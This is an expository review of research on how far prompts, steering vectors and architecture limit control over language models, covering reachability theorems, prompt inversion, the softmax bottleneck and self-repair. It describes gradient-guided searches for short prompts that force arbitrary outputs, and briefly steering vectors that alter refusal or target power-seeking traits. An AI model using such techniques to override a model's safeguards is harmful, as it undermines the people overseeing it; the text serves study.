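It is hard to say whether a task is new to a model, but a narrower question has a definite answer: can any prompt make a model with fixed weights continue a given text with a particular output? In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study this question using standard terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can steer a system. An output *y* is reachable from a text $x_0$ if some prompt, placed in front of $x_0$, makes the model continue with *y*. The reachable set contains all such outputs, and the model is controllable if every output is reachable from every text. They assume that the model always picks its most likely token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output.

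Full controllability is impossible with short prompts for any text generator of this kind, whatever its architecture. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows roughly $V^k$ prompts of up to *k* tokens, but $V^{k+1}$ outputs of *k* + 1 tokens. If *V* is 65,536, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the eleven-token outputs. This matters little in practice because nearly all of those outputs are gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a graded measure, the share of targets in a dataset that prompts of up to *k* tokens fail to reach.

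### A bound for one attention layer

Their theorem is about the vectors that a single attention layer produces. As with a prefix, a prompt that takes a share $A_i$ of the attention changes the weighted sum of values at position *i* from $t_i$ to $(1-A_i)\,t_i + A_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. Suppose the target is some vector $y^*$. The text's own contribution $t_i$ usually has a part $t_i^\perp$ that is perpendicular to $y^*$, and the prompt has to cancel it exactly:

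$$(1-A_i)\,t_i^\perp + A_i u_i^\perp = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|t_i^\perp\| = \frac{A_i}{1-A_i}\,\|u_i^\perp\|.$$

Both factors on the right have an upper limit. The first is the prompt's total of exponentiated scores divided by the text's total, $Z_i$. No score can exceed $\alpha = \sigma_q \sigma_k M_u M_x / \sqrt{d_k}$. Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_k$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, meaning the most by which each can stretch a vector, and $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest prompt vector and the longest text vector. A prompt of *k* tokens therefore contributes at most $k e^\alpha$ to the total. The second factor is at most $\sigma_v M_u$, where $\sigma_v$ is the largest singular value of the value matrix, because an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

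$$\|t_i^\perp\| > \frac{k\,e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{Z_i}.$$

In that case the text pulls the output further in a wrong direction than *k* tokens can correct. The limit on this correction grows in proportion to *k*, and one can calculate it from the weights and the text without trying any prompts.

The theorem excludes very little. If prompt vectors and text vectors have the same maximum length *M*, which normalisation roughly ensures, the left side is at most $\sigma_v M$, because $t_i$ is itself an average of value vectors. The condition can therefore hold only if $k e^\alpha$ is smaller than $Z_i$. But $Z_i$ is a sum over at most *m* text tokens, each contributing at most $e^\alpha$, so the theorem can never exclude a target for a prompt at least as long as the text. For shorter prompts, it can do so only if the text's own scores are close to the theoretical maximum. For example, if $\alpha$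 is 10 and no score in a 32-token text is above 5, $Z_i$ is at most about 4,750 while $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000, so the theorem excludes nothing, even for a one-token prompt.

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. The bound also covers only attention, and they say that analyzing several layers with non-linear steps between them is an open problem.

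### How many next tokens a short prompt can produce

Their experiments used whole models and a single next token as the target. They took texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most likely continuation. For prompts of up to three tokens, they worked backwards from the text, trying every vocabulary item at each step and keeping the best. For longer prompts, they started from random tokens and repeatedly replaced some, using gradients to choose promising replacements. The table gives the share of targets they reached.

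| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row, based on 616 targets, is the most surprising because a short prompt moved almost half of the targets to first place. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so a typical target in this test ranked around 32,000th before the prompt. Four or fewer prompt tokens were enough for some of the least likely tokens. Among the targets the search reached, the number of prompt tokens needed hardly depended on the original rank. An output's very low probability is therefore poor evidence that no short prompt can produce it.

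These percentages are lower bounds. Finding a prompt proves that the target is reachable, but a failed search proves nothing, and this one stopped after 34 rounds, or about two minutes per target on the smaller models. The 54% of random targets that it missed are undecided. The theorem can't settle them, because it limits the vectors inside one layer and not the token that the whole model picks. (The output layer can make some tokens unreachable for every prompt, but that is a separate argument.)

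The theorem suggests that longer prompts should reach more targets, and they did. The share of missed targets fell roughly exponentially with prompt length, though the theorem does not predict an exponential decline. Bhargava and colleagues did not test outputs of several tokens.

### Estimating control by sampling

Such a search often finds prompts that nobody would write. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) studies control through ordinary requests instead. A user asks for a text with a measurable property, for example a story that is 25% formal. A program measures the result, and the user replies with a correction, for up to five turns. The reachable set now contains the measured values that some series of requests can produce from a given conversation opening. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening, or in practice from at least 90% of them.

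To estimate a reachable set, Cheng and colleagues divide the scale into *N* bins, draw *m* requests at random from a distribution of their choice, and record which bins the results fall into. If the requests hit a bin with probability at least *p*, all *m* samples miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

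$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, and in any case at least *N*. With ten bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, that is 104 conversations. In a check on one model, about 40 were enough. For the controllable set, they repeat the procedure from many openings and keep only the bins that they reached every time. A bin that is reachable from fewer than 90% of openings has less than a 0.25% chance of surviving 57 of them.

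The guarantee requires no assumptions about the architecture, so it applies to any model. But it holds only for the chosen measuring program and the chosen distributions of requests and openings. An empty bin is one that these requests rarely hit, so a differently worded request might still hit it easily. The attention theorem covers every prompt of a given length, but it excludes almost nothing.

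Cheng and colleagues tested three language models with three to four billion parameters, and the results varied a great deal between tasks:

- **Formality.** No model covered the full range within five turns when the first request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did and SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot when told that their last answer was too formal or too informal.
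- **Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters.** Gemma3-4B was controllable over 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B over 18% and Qwen3-4B over 7%. Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.
- **An even or an odd number.** Only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable.
- **A string of 1 to 10 characters.** Gemma3-4B did best, with 80% of the lengths.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks and found that the larger ones were more controllable. These failures therefore look like weaknesses of particular small models and give little reason to suspect a limit of the transformer architecture.

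A value can also be reachable even though asking for it doesn't reliably produce it. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range of saturations, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

### Why different prompts give different states

Many prompts lead to the same next token, but almost surely no two lead to the same internal state. To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights for each pair of prompts that gives the two prompts different states, and they construct it by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, switching off every layer is enough, because the state is then the embedding of the last token and its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, a single attention head can attend almost entirely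 to the first difference and copy it to the last position.

The argument about training is that a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, apart from exceptions of measure zero, cannot flatten a region with volume into one with none. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, training therefore has zero probability of ending on one of the rare weight settings where two prompts collide. The proof requires a smooth activation function such as GELU, so it does not cover ReLU, and it assumes exact arithmetic.

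Nikolaou and colleagues then searched trained models for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose last-token states are less than one millionth apart. They compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs per model, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Their algorithm SipIt recovers a prompt from its states at one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries vocabulary items until one reproduces that state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

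This result is about injectivity, meaning that no two prompts share a state, and leaves open whether every state belongs to some prompt (surjectivity). *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a strictly invertible model would need both properties, and that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense, for the kind of inputs they actually receive.

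### Steered states that match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues use the same technique to prove, for three kinds of steering vector, that no prompt produces the steered states. For a random vector, the proof is close to a simple counting argument. Prompts can produce only countably many states, and a random shift will not land exactly on one of them.

In practice, steering vectors are usually differences between the model's average states on two sets of examples, so the same weights determine both the vector and the states that prompts can produce. A steered state can therefore exactly match the state from another prompt. Suppose the first set contained only the prompt $s'$ and the second only the prompt $s$. The vector would be the state of $s'$ minus the state of $s$, and adding it to the state of $s$ would give exactly the state of $s'$. The second theorem excludes this case by requiring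 at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Prompts for chat models usually violate the last assumption because they all start with the same special token. The proof seems to require only the weaker condition that the two sets do not differ in exactly the way that $s$ and $s'$ do, so the theorem can probably be extended to these prompts.

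The third theorem covers a steering vector chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one position. Such a vector always exists. But steering adds the same vector at every position, and the next position would almost surely need a different one, so the match ends after a single token.

The experiments used three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, of roughly half a billion to one billion parameters. One steering vector affected whether the model refused requests, another changed its persona, and each was tested on ten prompts. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered states but failed on steered states at the first token, for every model and prompt. The state at that position depends on only one token, so the search there is exhaustive. This also makes the test an easy one for the theory to pass, because there are only as many candidate states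 as vocabulary items.

Mishra and colleagues next made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, even without a match. In most cases it returned the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. This is less surprising given a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, which shows that SipIt still finds the original prompt if the disturbance at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

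SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 example questions, each with a steered model's answer, before the test question. If the examples had the same internal effect as steering, the states on the test question should have moved towards the steered ones. In Llama, the states were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. The trend was flatter in the other two models, and no prompt came close to reproducing the steered states.

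### From states back to behaviour

The paper's theorems are about exact equality between states, so they do not support the conclusion in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

The theorems apply at every steering strength except zero, including strengths too small to change a single word of output, so they cannot be used to distinguish a vector that transforms the model's behaviour from one that has no visible effect. For example, if the reachable states were the whole numbers on a line and steering shifted each by 0.001, every shifted point would be unreachable, yet only a thousandth away from a reachable one. Rounding to the nearest whole number would turn 7.001 back into 7. A shift of 0.4, or of one billionth, would also make every shifted point unreachable.

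When a model chooses the most likely token, a whole region of states leads to the same choice. A prompt can therefore reproduce a steered answer without coming close to the steered state, as long as it brings the model into the right region at each step. In the test with examples, Llama's answers became more like the steered ones at 32 and 64 examples, while its states moved further from the steered states. In a smaller test, Mishra and colleagues included a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but its states still did not match the steered ones. Distance between states is a poor guide to behaviour in the other direction too, since the prompt whose states were closest in the nearest-token test did not produce the steered behaviour.

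Mishra and colleagues also conclude, more cautiously and correctly, that a prompt can't necessarily produce a behaviour just because a steering vector can. This doesn't show that no prompt can produce it, which would require proving that every prompt's states stay outside the region that leads to the behaviour.

Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to a steered state, and the countability of prompts does not settle it. Fractions are countable too, yet some fraction lies as close as one likes to any real number. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so some gaps must remain. Cutting each of 2,048 dimensions in half divides the space into about $10^{616}$ cells, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of 121 tokens. There are thus enough prompts to put one in every cell, but whether they spread out this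 way depends on the trained weights.

The counting argument does not apply to soft prompts, because their vectors can vary continuously. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern architectures are almost always surjective, meaning that every output of such a block is reachable if its input can be any set of vectors. In a preliminary test by Mishra and colleagues, soft prompts of up to 15 vectors failed to reproduce the steered answers, but this does not show that no soft prompt could.

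The theorems also assume infinitely precise numbers. If a computer stores only two decimals, 7.001 becomes 7.00 and is reachable again. Real models store thousands of numbers per state at higher precision, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely, but its probability is no longer zero. A steering vector smaller than the rounding error leaves the state exactly as the original prompt produced it. Mishra and colleagues note that their theory does not cover quantisation (storing a model's numbers at low precision to save memory), but they repeated the experiments on a 4-bit version of Llama and again found no match. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that produced the same state in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, where the closest states were further apart than at full precision.

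## Limits from the width of the output layer and the residual stream

The output matrix turns any final state, whether produced by a prompt or a steering vector, into one score per token. A model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens computes 128,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so it cannot set every score independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) calls this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

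### The rank of the scores

Let $h_c$ be the final state in context *c* and $w_t$ the output vector of token *t*, so the token's score is $w_t^\top h_c$. Yang and colleagues arrange all the scores in a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. This matrix is the product of a matrix with *d* columns and a matrix with *d* rows, so its rank is at most *d*, however many contexts there are. Softmax turns scores into log-probabilities by subtracting a single number from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank greater than *d* + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, no matter how good its other layers are.

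The proof is complete, but nobody can measure the rank of a natural language. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it is very high because subtle differences in context change which word is likely to come next. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They tested this by averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the conjecture, though the averaging may also help for other reasons.

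### Tokens that can never be the top choice

For control, it matters more whether a model can produce a given token at all. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that the output layer can prevent this. Suppose that the output vector of token *p* lies inside the convex hull of the other output vectors, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all. Then $w_p$ is a weighted average of the others, with positive weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, and for every state *h*

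$$w_p^\top h = \sum_i \lambda_i\, w_i^\top h \le \max_i\, w_i^\top h.$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number it includes, so some other token always scores at least as high as *p*. Prompts, prefixes, steering vectors and edits to earlier layers can only change *h*, so none of them can make *p* the sole top choice, though changing the output matrix can. A model that samples its tokens may still produce *p*, but never with a probability above one half.

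The simplest case has a width of one and three tokens with output vectors −1, 0 and 1. For a hidden state $h$, their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$. The third token scores highest if $h$ is positive, and the first if $h$ is negative. At $h = 0$ all three tie, and the middle token reaches its maximum probability of one third.

A bias term, a fixed number added to each token's score, can change this. If the middle token has a positive bias *b* and the others have none, the scores are $-h$, $b$ and $h$, and the middle token wins whenever *h* lies between $-b$ and *b*. With $b = 1$, its probability at $h = 0$ is 58%. In general, a token can never win outright if some weighted average of the other tokens' output vectors equals its own vector and the same weighted average of their biases is at least as large as its own bias. Demeter and colleagues dismissed biases as irrelevant because they were small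 in the models they studied, but even a small bias can be enough, as in this example.

Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small LSTMs with widths of 50 to 200. Their approximate detector flagged thousands, but they had tuned it to flag at least 1,000 words per model, so the counts mean little. However, in one model of width 100, even the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities reached only 8.6% on average, compared with 92.9% for the unflagged words. At a width of 200, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%, so the effect was already weaker.

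Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested the prediction on 150 public models with an exact method. A token *t* can win if some state *h* satisfies

$$(w_i - w_t)^\top h + b_i - b_t < 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i,$$

and a linear programme either finds such a state or proves that none exists within the allowed range. This is too slow for a whole vocabulary, so they first ran a quick search. It starts from $h = w_t$. If another token wins there, the search reflects *h* across the plane on which the two tokens tie, and repeats this up to 2,500 times. Only the tokens that never win go on to the linear programme.

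None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had a token that could never get the highest score. The quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 models came from one family of 32 with a width of 512 and a bias term. Nearly all of the affected tokens were single characters or encoding artefacts, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) describes the same check on two more transformers, neither of which had any such tokens.

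Random vectors show why unreachable tokens are rare. If each output vector consists of 4,096 random numbers of typical size 1, setting $h = w_t$ gives token *t* a score of about 4,096. The other scores are typically about 64 in size, and the largest of 128,000 would be about 300. Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens among 10,000 random output vectors once the width exceeds about 30. Training can arrange the vectors less favourably, but width alone does not predict when it will. Unreachable tokens were easier to rule out in translation models of width 256 than in the models of width 1,024 from which they were distilled.

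The theorem is correct, but the tokens in the tested language models do not meet its condition. Anyone with a model's weights can check that condition exactly, which is unusual for an architectural argument. However, a token that passes this check may still be outside every prompt's reachable set, because the search considers every possible *h*, including states that the earlier layers may never produce.

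### Where the rank limit does bind

A model can sometimes produce each of several tokens with near certainty and still be unable to produce a particular mixture of them. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the example of king, queen, man and woman, whose output vectors tend to form a parallelogram. If they form an exact one, then $w_{king} + w_{woman} = w_{queen} + w_{man}$, and without biases it follows that in every context

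$$P(king)\,P(woman) = P(queen)\,P(man).$$

Suppose the next word should be "king" or "woman", with a 50% chance of each. If the output vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, a model that gives those two words equal probability can give each at most 25%. This is because "queen" and "man" must together get at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together. Trained vectors form only a rough parallelogram, so the limit is less strict in practice.

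Width also restricts complete rankings of the tokens. Grivas and colleagues show that with four tokens and a width of two, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur. Changing the weights changes which orders can occur, but the number stays at 12.

The limit is much looser for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a width of two is enough to give the correct top token, with the correct probability, in every context. For example, the output vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle. Pointing *h* at a token's vector then makes that token the top choice, and lengthening *h* raises its probability from 1/*V* towards 1. This would be impractical, because with 50,000 tokens on a circle of radius one, *h* would need a length of about 127 million before the top score exceeded the next by one.

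Real models are far wider, and Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities* that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for the *m* most likely tokens, where *m* can be rather large. The rank limit therefore mainly affects unlikely tokens, so it is a weak reason to rule out methods that only need to change what a model usually writes.

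Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck mainly harms training. The error signal starts as one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the output matrix compresses it to *d* numbers as it passes back to earlier layers. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, this step removed 95–99% of the signal's size. They also trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same body but output matrices of different ranks. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. They then trained a model on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this pattern almost perfectly, but with 131,072 symbols the model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried. If they are right, the output layer slows learning and can even keep a model from learning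 simple patterns it can represent.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that a low-rank output matrix also restricts the model's predictions, so the comparison of ranks cannot isolate the effect of the error signal. Murugan kept the normal predictions and reduced only the rank of the error signal sent back. At half rank, this raised the loss by 0.06, while a half-rank output matrix raised it by 0.18. The part of the signal that does not reach the earlier layers still trains the output matrix. Murugan's models had at most 2.3 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown, but the objection to the comparison of ranks holds at any scale. Murugan also offers a simpler explanation for the failure on the artificial language. The language had 131,072 symbols, and the training data contained only about five separate texts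 per symbol.

The bottleneck may limit small language models more than large ones. Godey and Artzi cite a 2024 study by Godey and others that linked it to a drop in small models' performance. The model's representations can degenerate at the same time as the drop, but that does not establish which causes the other.

### How many directions fit into the residual stream

A similar limit applies to the residual stream. It has *d* dimensions, so at most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, and a model of width 4,096 allows at most 4,096 exactly independent controls. If 4,097 linear probes each read one quantity from the stream, at least one quantity is a fixed combination of the others, so no intervention on the stream can set them all independently.

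The count changes completely if a small overlap is acceptable. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The squares of a direction's cosines with *d* perpendicular axes sum to one, so their average is $1/d$ and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Large overlaps are very unlikely. The chance that two random directions have a cosine beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that at least

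$$N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions fit with every overlap below $\varepsilon$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general result that the number grows exponentially with the width. For $d = 4{,}096$, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 4,096 that are exactly perpendicular, so the advantage depends heavily on how much overlap one tolerates.

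Trained models appear to use this room. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. That is far more features than the model has dimensions.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature *j* a direction $a_j$ along which the model writes it and a probe $b_j$ with which later layers read it. If the features have strengths $z_j$, the reading for feature *i* is

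$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j\, b_i^\top a_j.$$

Every term with $j \ne i$ is interference. If the feature directions are random and *k* features of equal strength are active, the error is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. At a width of $d = 4{,}096$, that is 5% for ten active features, 16% for a hundred and 49% for a thousand.

A guarantee for every combination of *k* features is harder to get, because the errors might all have the same sign and add up. Keeping each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough, and by the formula for *N* this takes a width of about $4k^2 \ln m/\varepsilon^2$ for *m* features. With a million features and a tolerated error of one half, a width of 4,096 guarantees accurate readings only when at most four features are active. Garg and colleagues prove that with linear probes the width must grow almost as fast as the square of *k*, so no arrangement can do much better. With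 non-linear decoding, the required width grows only in proportion to $k \log(m/k)$.

Such estimates are also sensitive to details. In *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a poor choice of one bias value reduces the number of features a layer can handle from *m* to the fourth root of *m*, for example from a million to 32.

A count of dimensions or ranks is reliable for claims about exact independence or about very many features at once, but it is a poor guide when small errors are acceptable and only a few features are active, as is usual in steering. The arguments that edited facts disturb one another and that unlearning damages knowledge worth keeping also rely on overlap between representations.

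### Steering in several directions at once

Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ along direction *u* moves the residual stream by $\alpha\, u^\top v$ along another direction *v*. If steering vectors were random, adding ten of equal length to a model of width 4,096 would change each one's effect by only about 5%.

Real steering vectors overlap far more than random directions do. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured vectors for five tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B and found a cosine of 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert. For this model's width, 0.46 is about 25 times the typical overlap of random directions. The vectors for another set of traits differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 in one layer, so the longest vector can dominate a plain sum. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and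 colleagues, 2026), which mostly uses Llama 2 7B Chat, reports a correlation of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs. Two vectors have ample room to be orthogonal in thousands of dimensions, so these pairs overlap because the traits are related, or because the examples used to compute the vectors are.

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic at the same time, with these scores in percent:

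| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after orthogonalising | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Reducing sycophancy cut warmth by 35 points, while adding warmth hardly changed sycophancy. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so overlap alone does not explain the difference. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that sycophancy was already close to its maximum.

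Their remedy is to switch to coordinates in which each steering vector is its own axis, adjust the values along those axes, and switch back. This recovered 12 points of warmth, but the score stayed well below the unsteered model's. By their formulas, adding a fixed amount to one of the new coordinates and switching back gives exactly the same state as adding the original vector, so switching coordinates cannot separate the traits by itself. The reason for the gain is unclear, but it probably comes from different steering strengths.

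Two feature vectors can overlap without interfering. Suppose a model writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. The probes (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) still read each feature without any contribution from the other, but both probes have a length of 1.67 and amplify noise accordingly. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that a feature's direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, not to their directions. Steering has to work with the existing probes, because they are part of the trained weights of later layers. The cosine between two steering vectors is therefore only a rough indicator of how they will interact.

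The cosine between two steering vectors seems to help predict whether they can be combined. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for output language and conciseness in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Adding both worked when each was added at its own best layer and the two were nearly perpendicular, but it became less reliable as their cosine rose in later layers.

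But removing the overlap isn't enough to make steering vectors combine well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, and applied up to four at once to two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. They tried orthogonalising the vectors, spreading them over different layers, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the traits became much weaker as they added vectors.

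Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector twice as long as each one, which pushes the state further from those the model normally processes and can make the text incoherent. Averaging them instead gives a vector half as long as each one, but leaves each trait with a quarter of its strength. Subbiah and colleagues found this trade-off between expression and coherence, and had to retune the strengths for each setting. A trained method in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) handled more attributes, but its performance also declined at nine or ten, long before the dimensions could have run out.

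## Predictions from the additive structure of the residual stream

Because the residual stream is a running sum, it is tempting to predict the effect of deleting a component, or of adding a steering vector, by simple addition. If $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding at the last position and $o_c$ is the output there of component *c* (an attention head or an MLP), the final score of token *t* is

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{S}\,w_t^\top\Big(x^{(0)} + \sum_c o_c\Big),$$

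where $w_t$ is the token's output vector and *S* is the factor by which the final normalisation divides. The term $w_t^\top o_c / S$ is the component's direct effect on the token. Elhage and colleagues took this further in models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They multiplied out the layers into a sum with one term for each path from the input to the output scores. With normalisation set aside and the attention patterns frozen, the scores are an exactly linear function of the input tokens.

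The formula guarantees only that the parts add up to the whole. We must also assume that the other parts and *S* stay the same to predict that deleting a component with a direct effect of +2 lowers the score by 2, or that adding a vector *v* to the stream changes the score by $w_t^\top v / S$. They usually don't stay the same, because every later layer computes its output from the altered stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on this inference, points out that even a network without residual connections is a "linear" sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. It advises researchers to judge steering by its results and not to justify it from the architecture.

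### How later layers compensate for a deleted component

Suppose an attention head directly adds 2 to the correct token's score, but deleting the head lowers that score by only 0.6. Later layers must have restored the other 1.4. A second head might have raised its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.9, or a later MLP might have been subtracting 1.4 in response to the first head's output and stopped when that output disappeared. In either case, judging the head by the effect of deleting it would underestimate its direct effect by 70%.

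McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured a similar amount of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual sentences to complete, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. For each sentence, they replaced one layer's output with its output on an unrelated sentence, then recorded every later layer's direct effect on the model's original top choice. In two examples, replacing an attention layer's output made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top choice's score, lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. On average, compensation was incomplete at every attention layer past the 13th.

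An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favor networks with backups. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have the same effect, though they did not test this.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads in several model families while running them on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the smaller models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero and the score drops by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token,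 and sometimes the score rose after the deletion.

Part of the repair happened even when no later head or MLP could respond, because the final normalisation changes too. If *S* becomes $S'$ after the deletion, and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$, the score changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}.$$

If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, it makes the stream longer, so removing it makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and enlarges everything that remains. With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although the scale changed by only 2%. In one small model, replacing a last-layer head's output with zeros could raise the correct token's score although the head's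 direct effect on it was positive, in which case the simple prediction gets the direction of the change wrong as well as its size.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although elsewhere they give 30% as its share of the self-repair. Much of the rest of the self-repair came from small sets of neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and the researchers doubted that self-repair has one clear explanation.

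Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) to the activation they have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict followed a nearly straight line,

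$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

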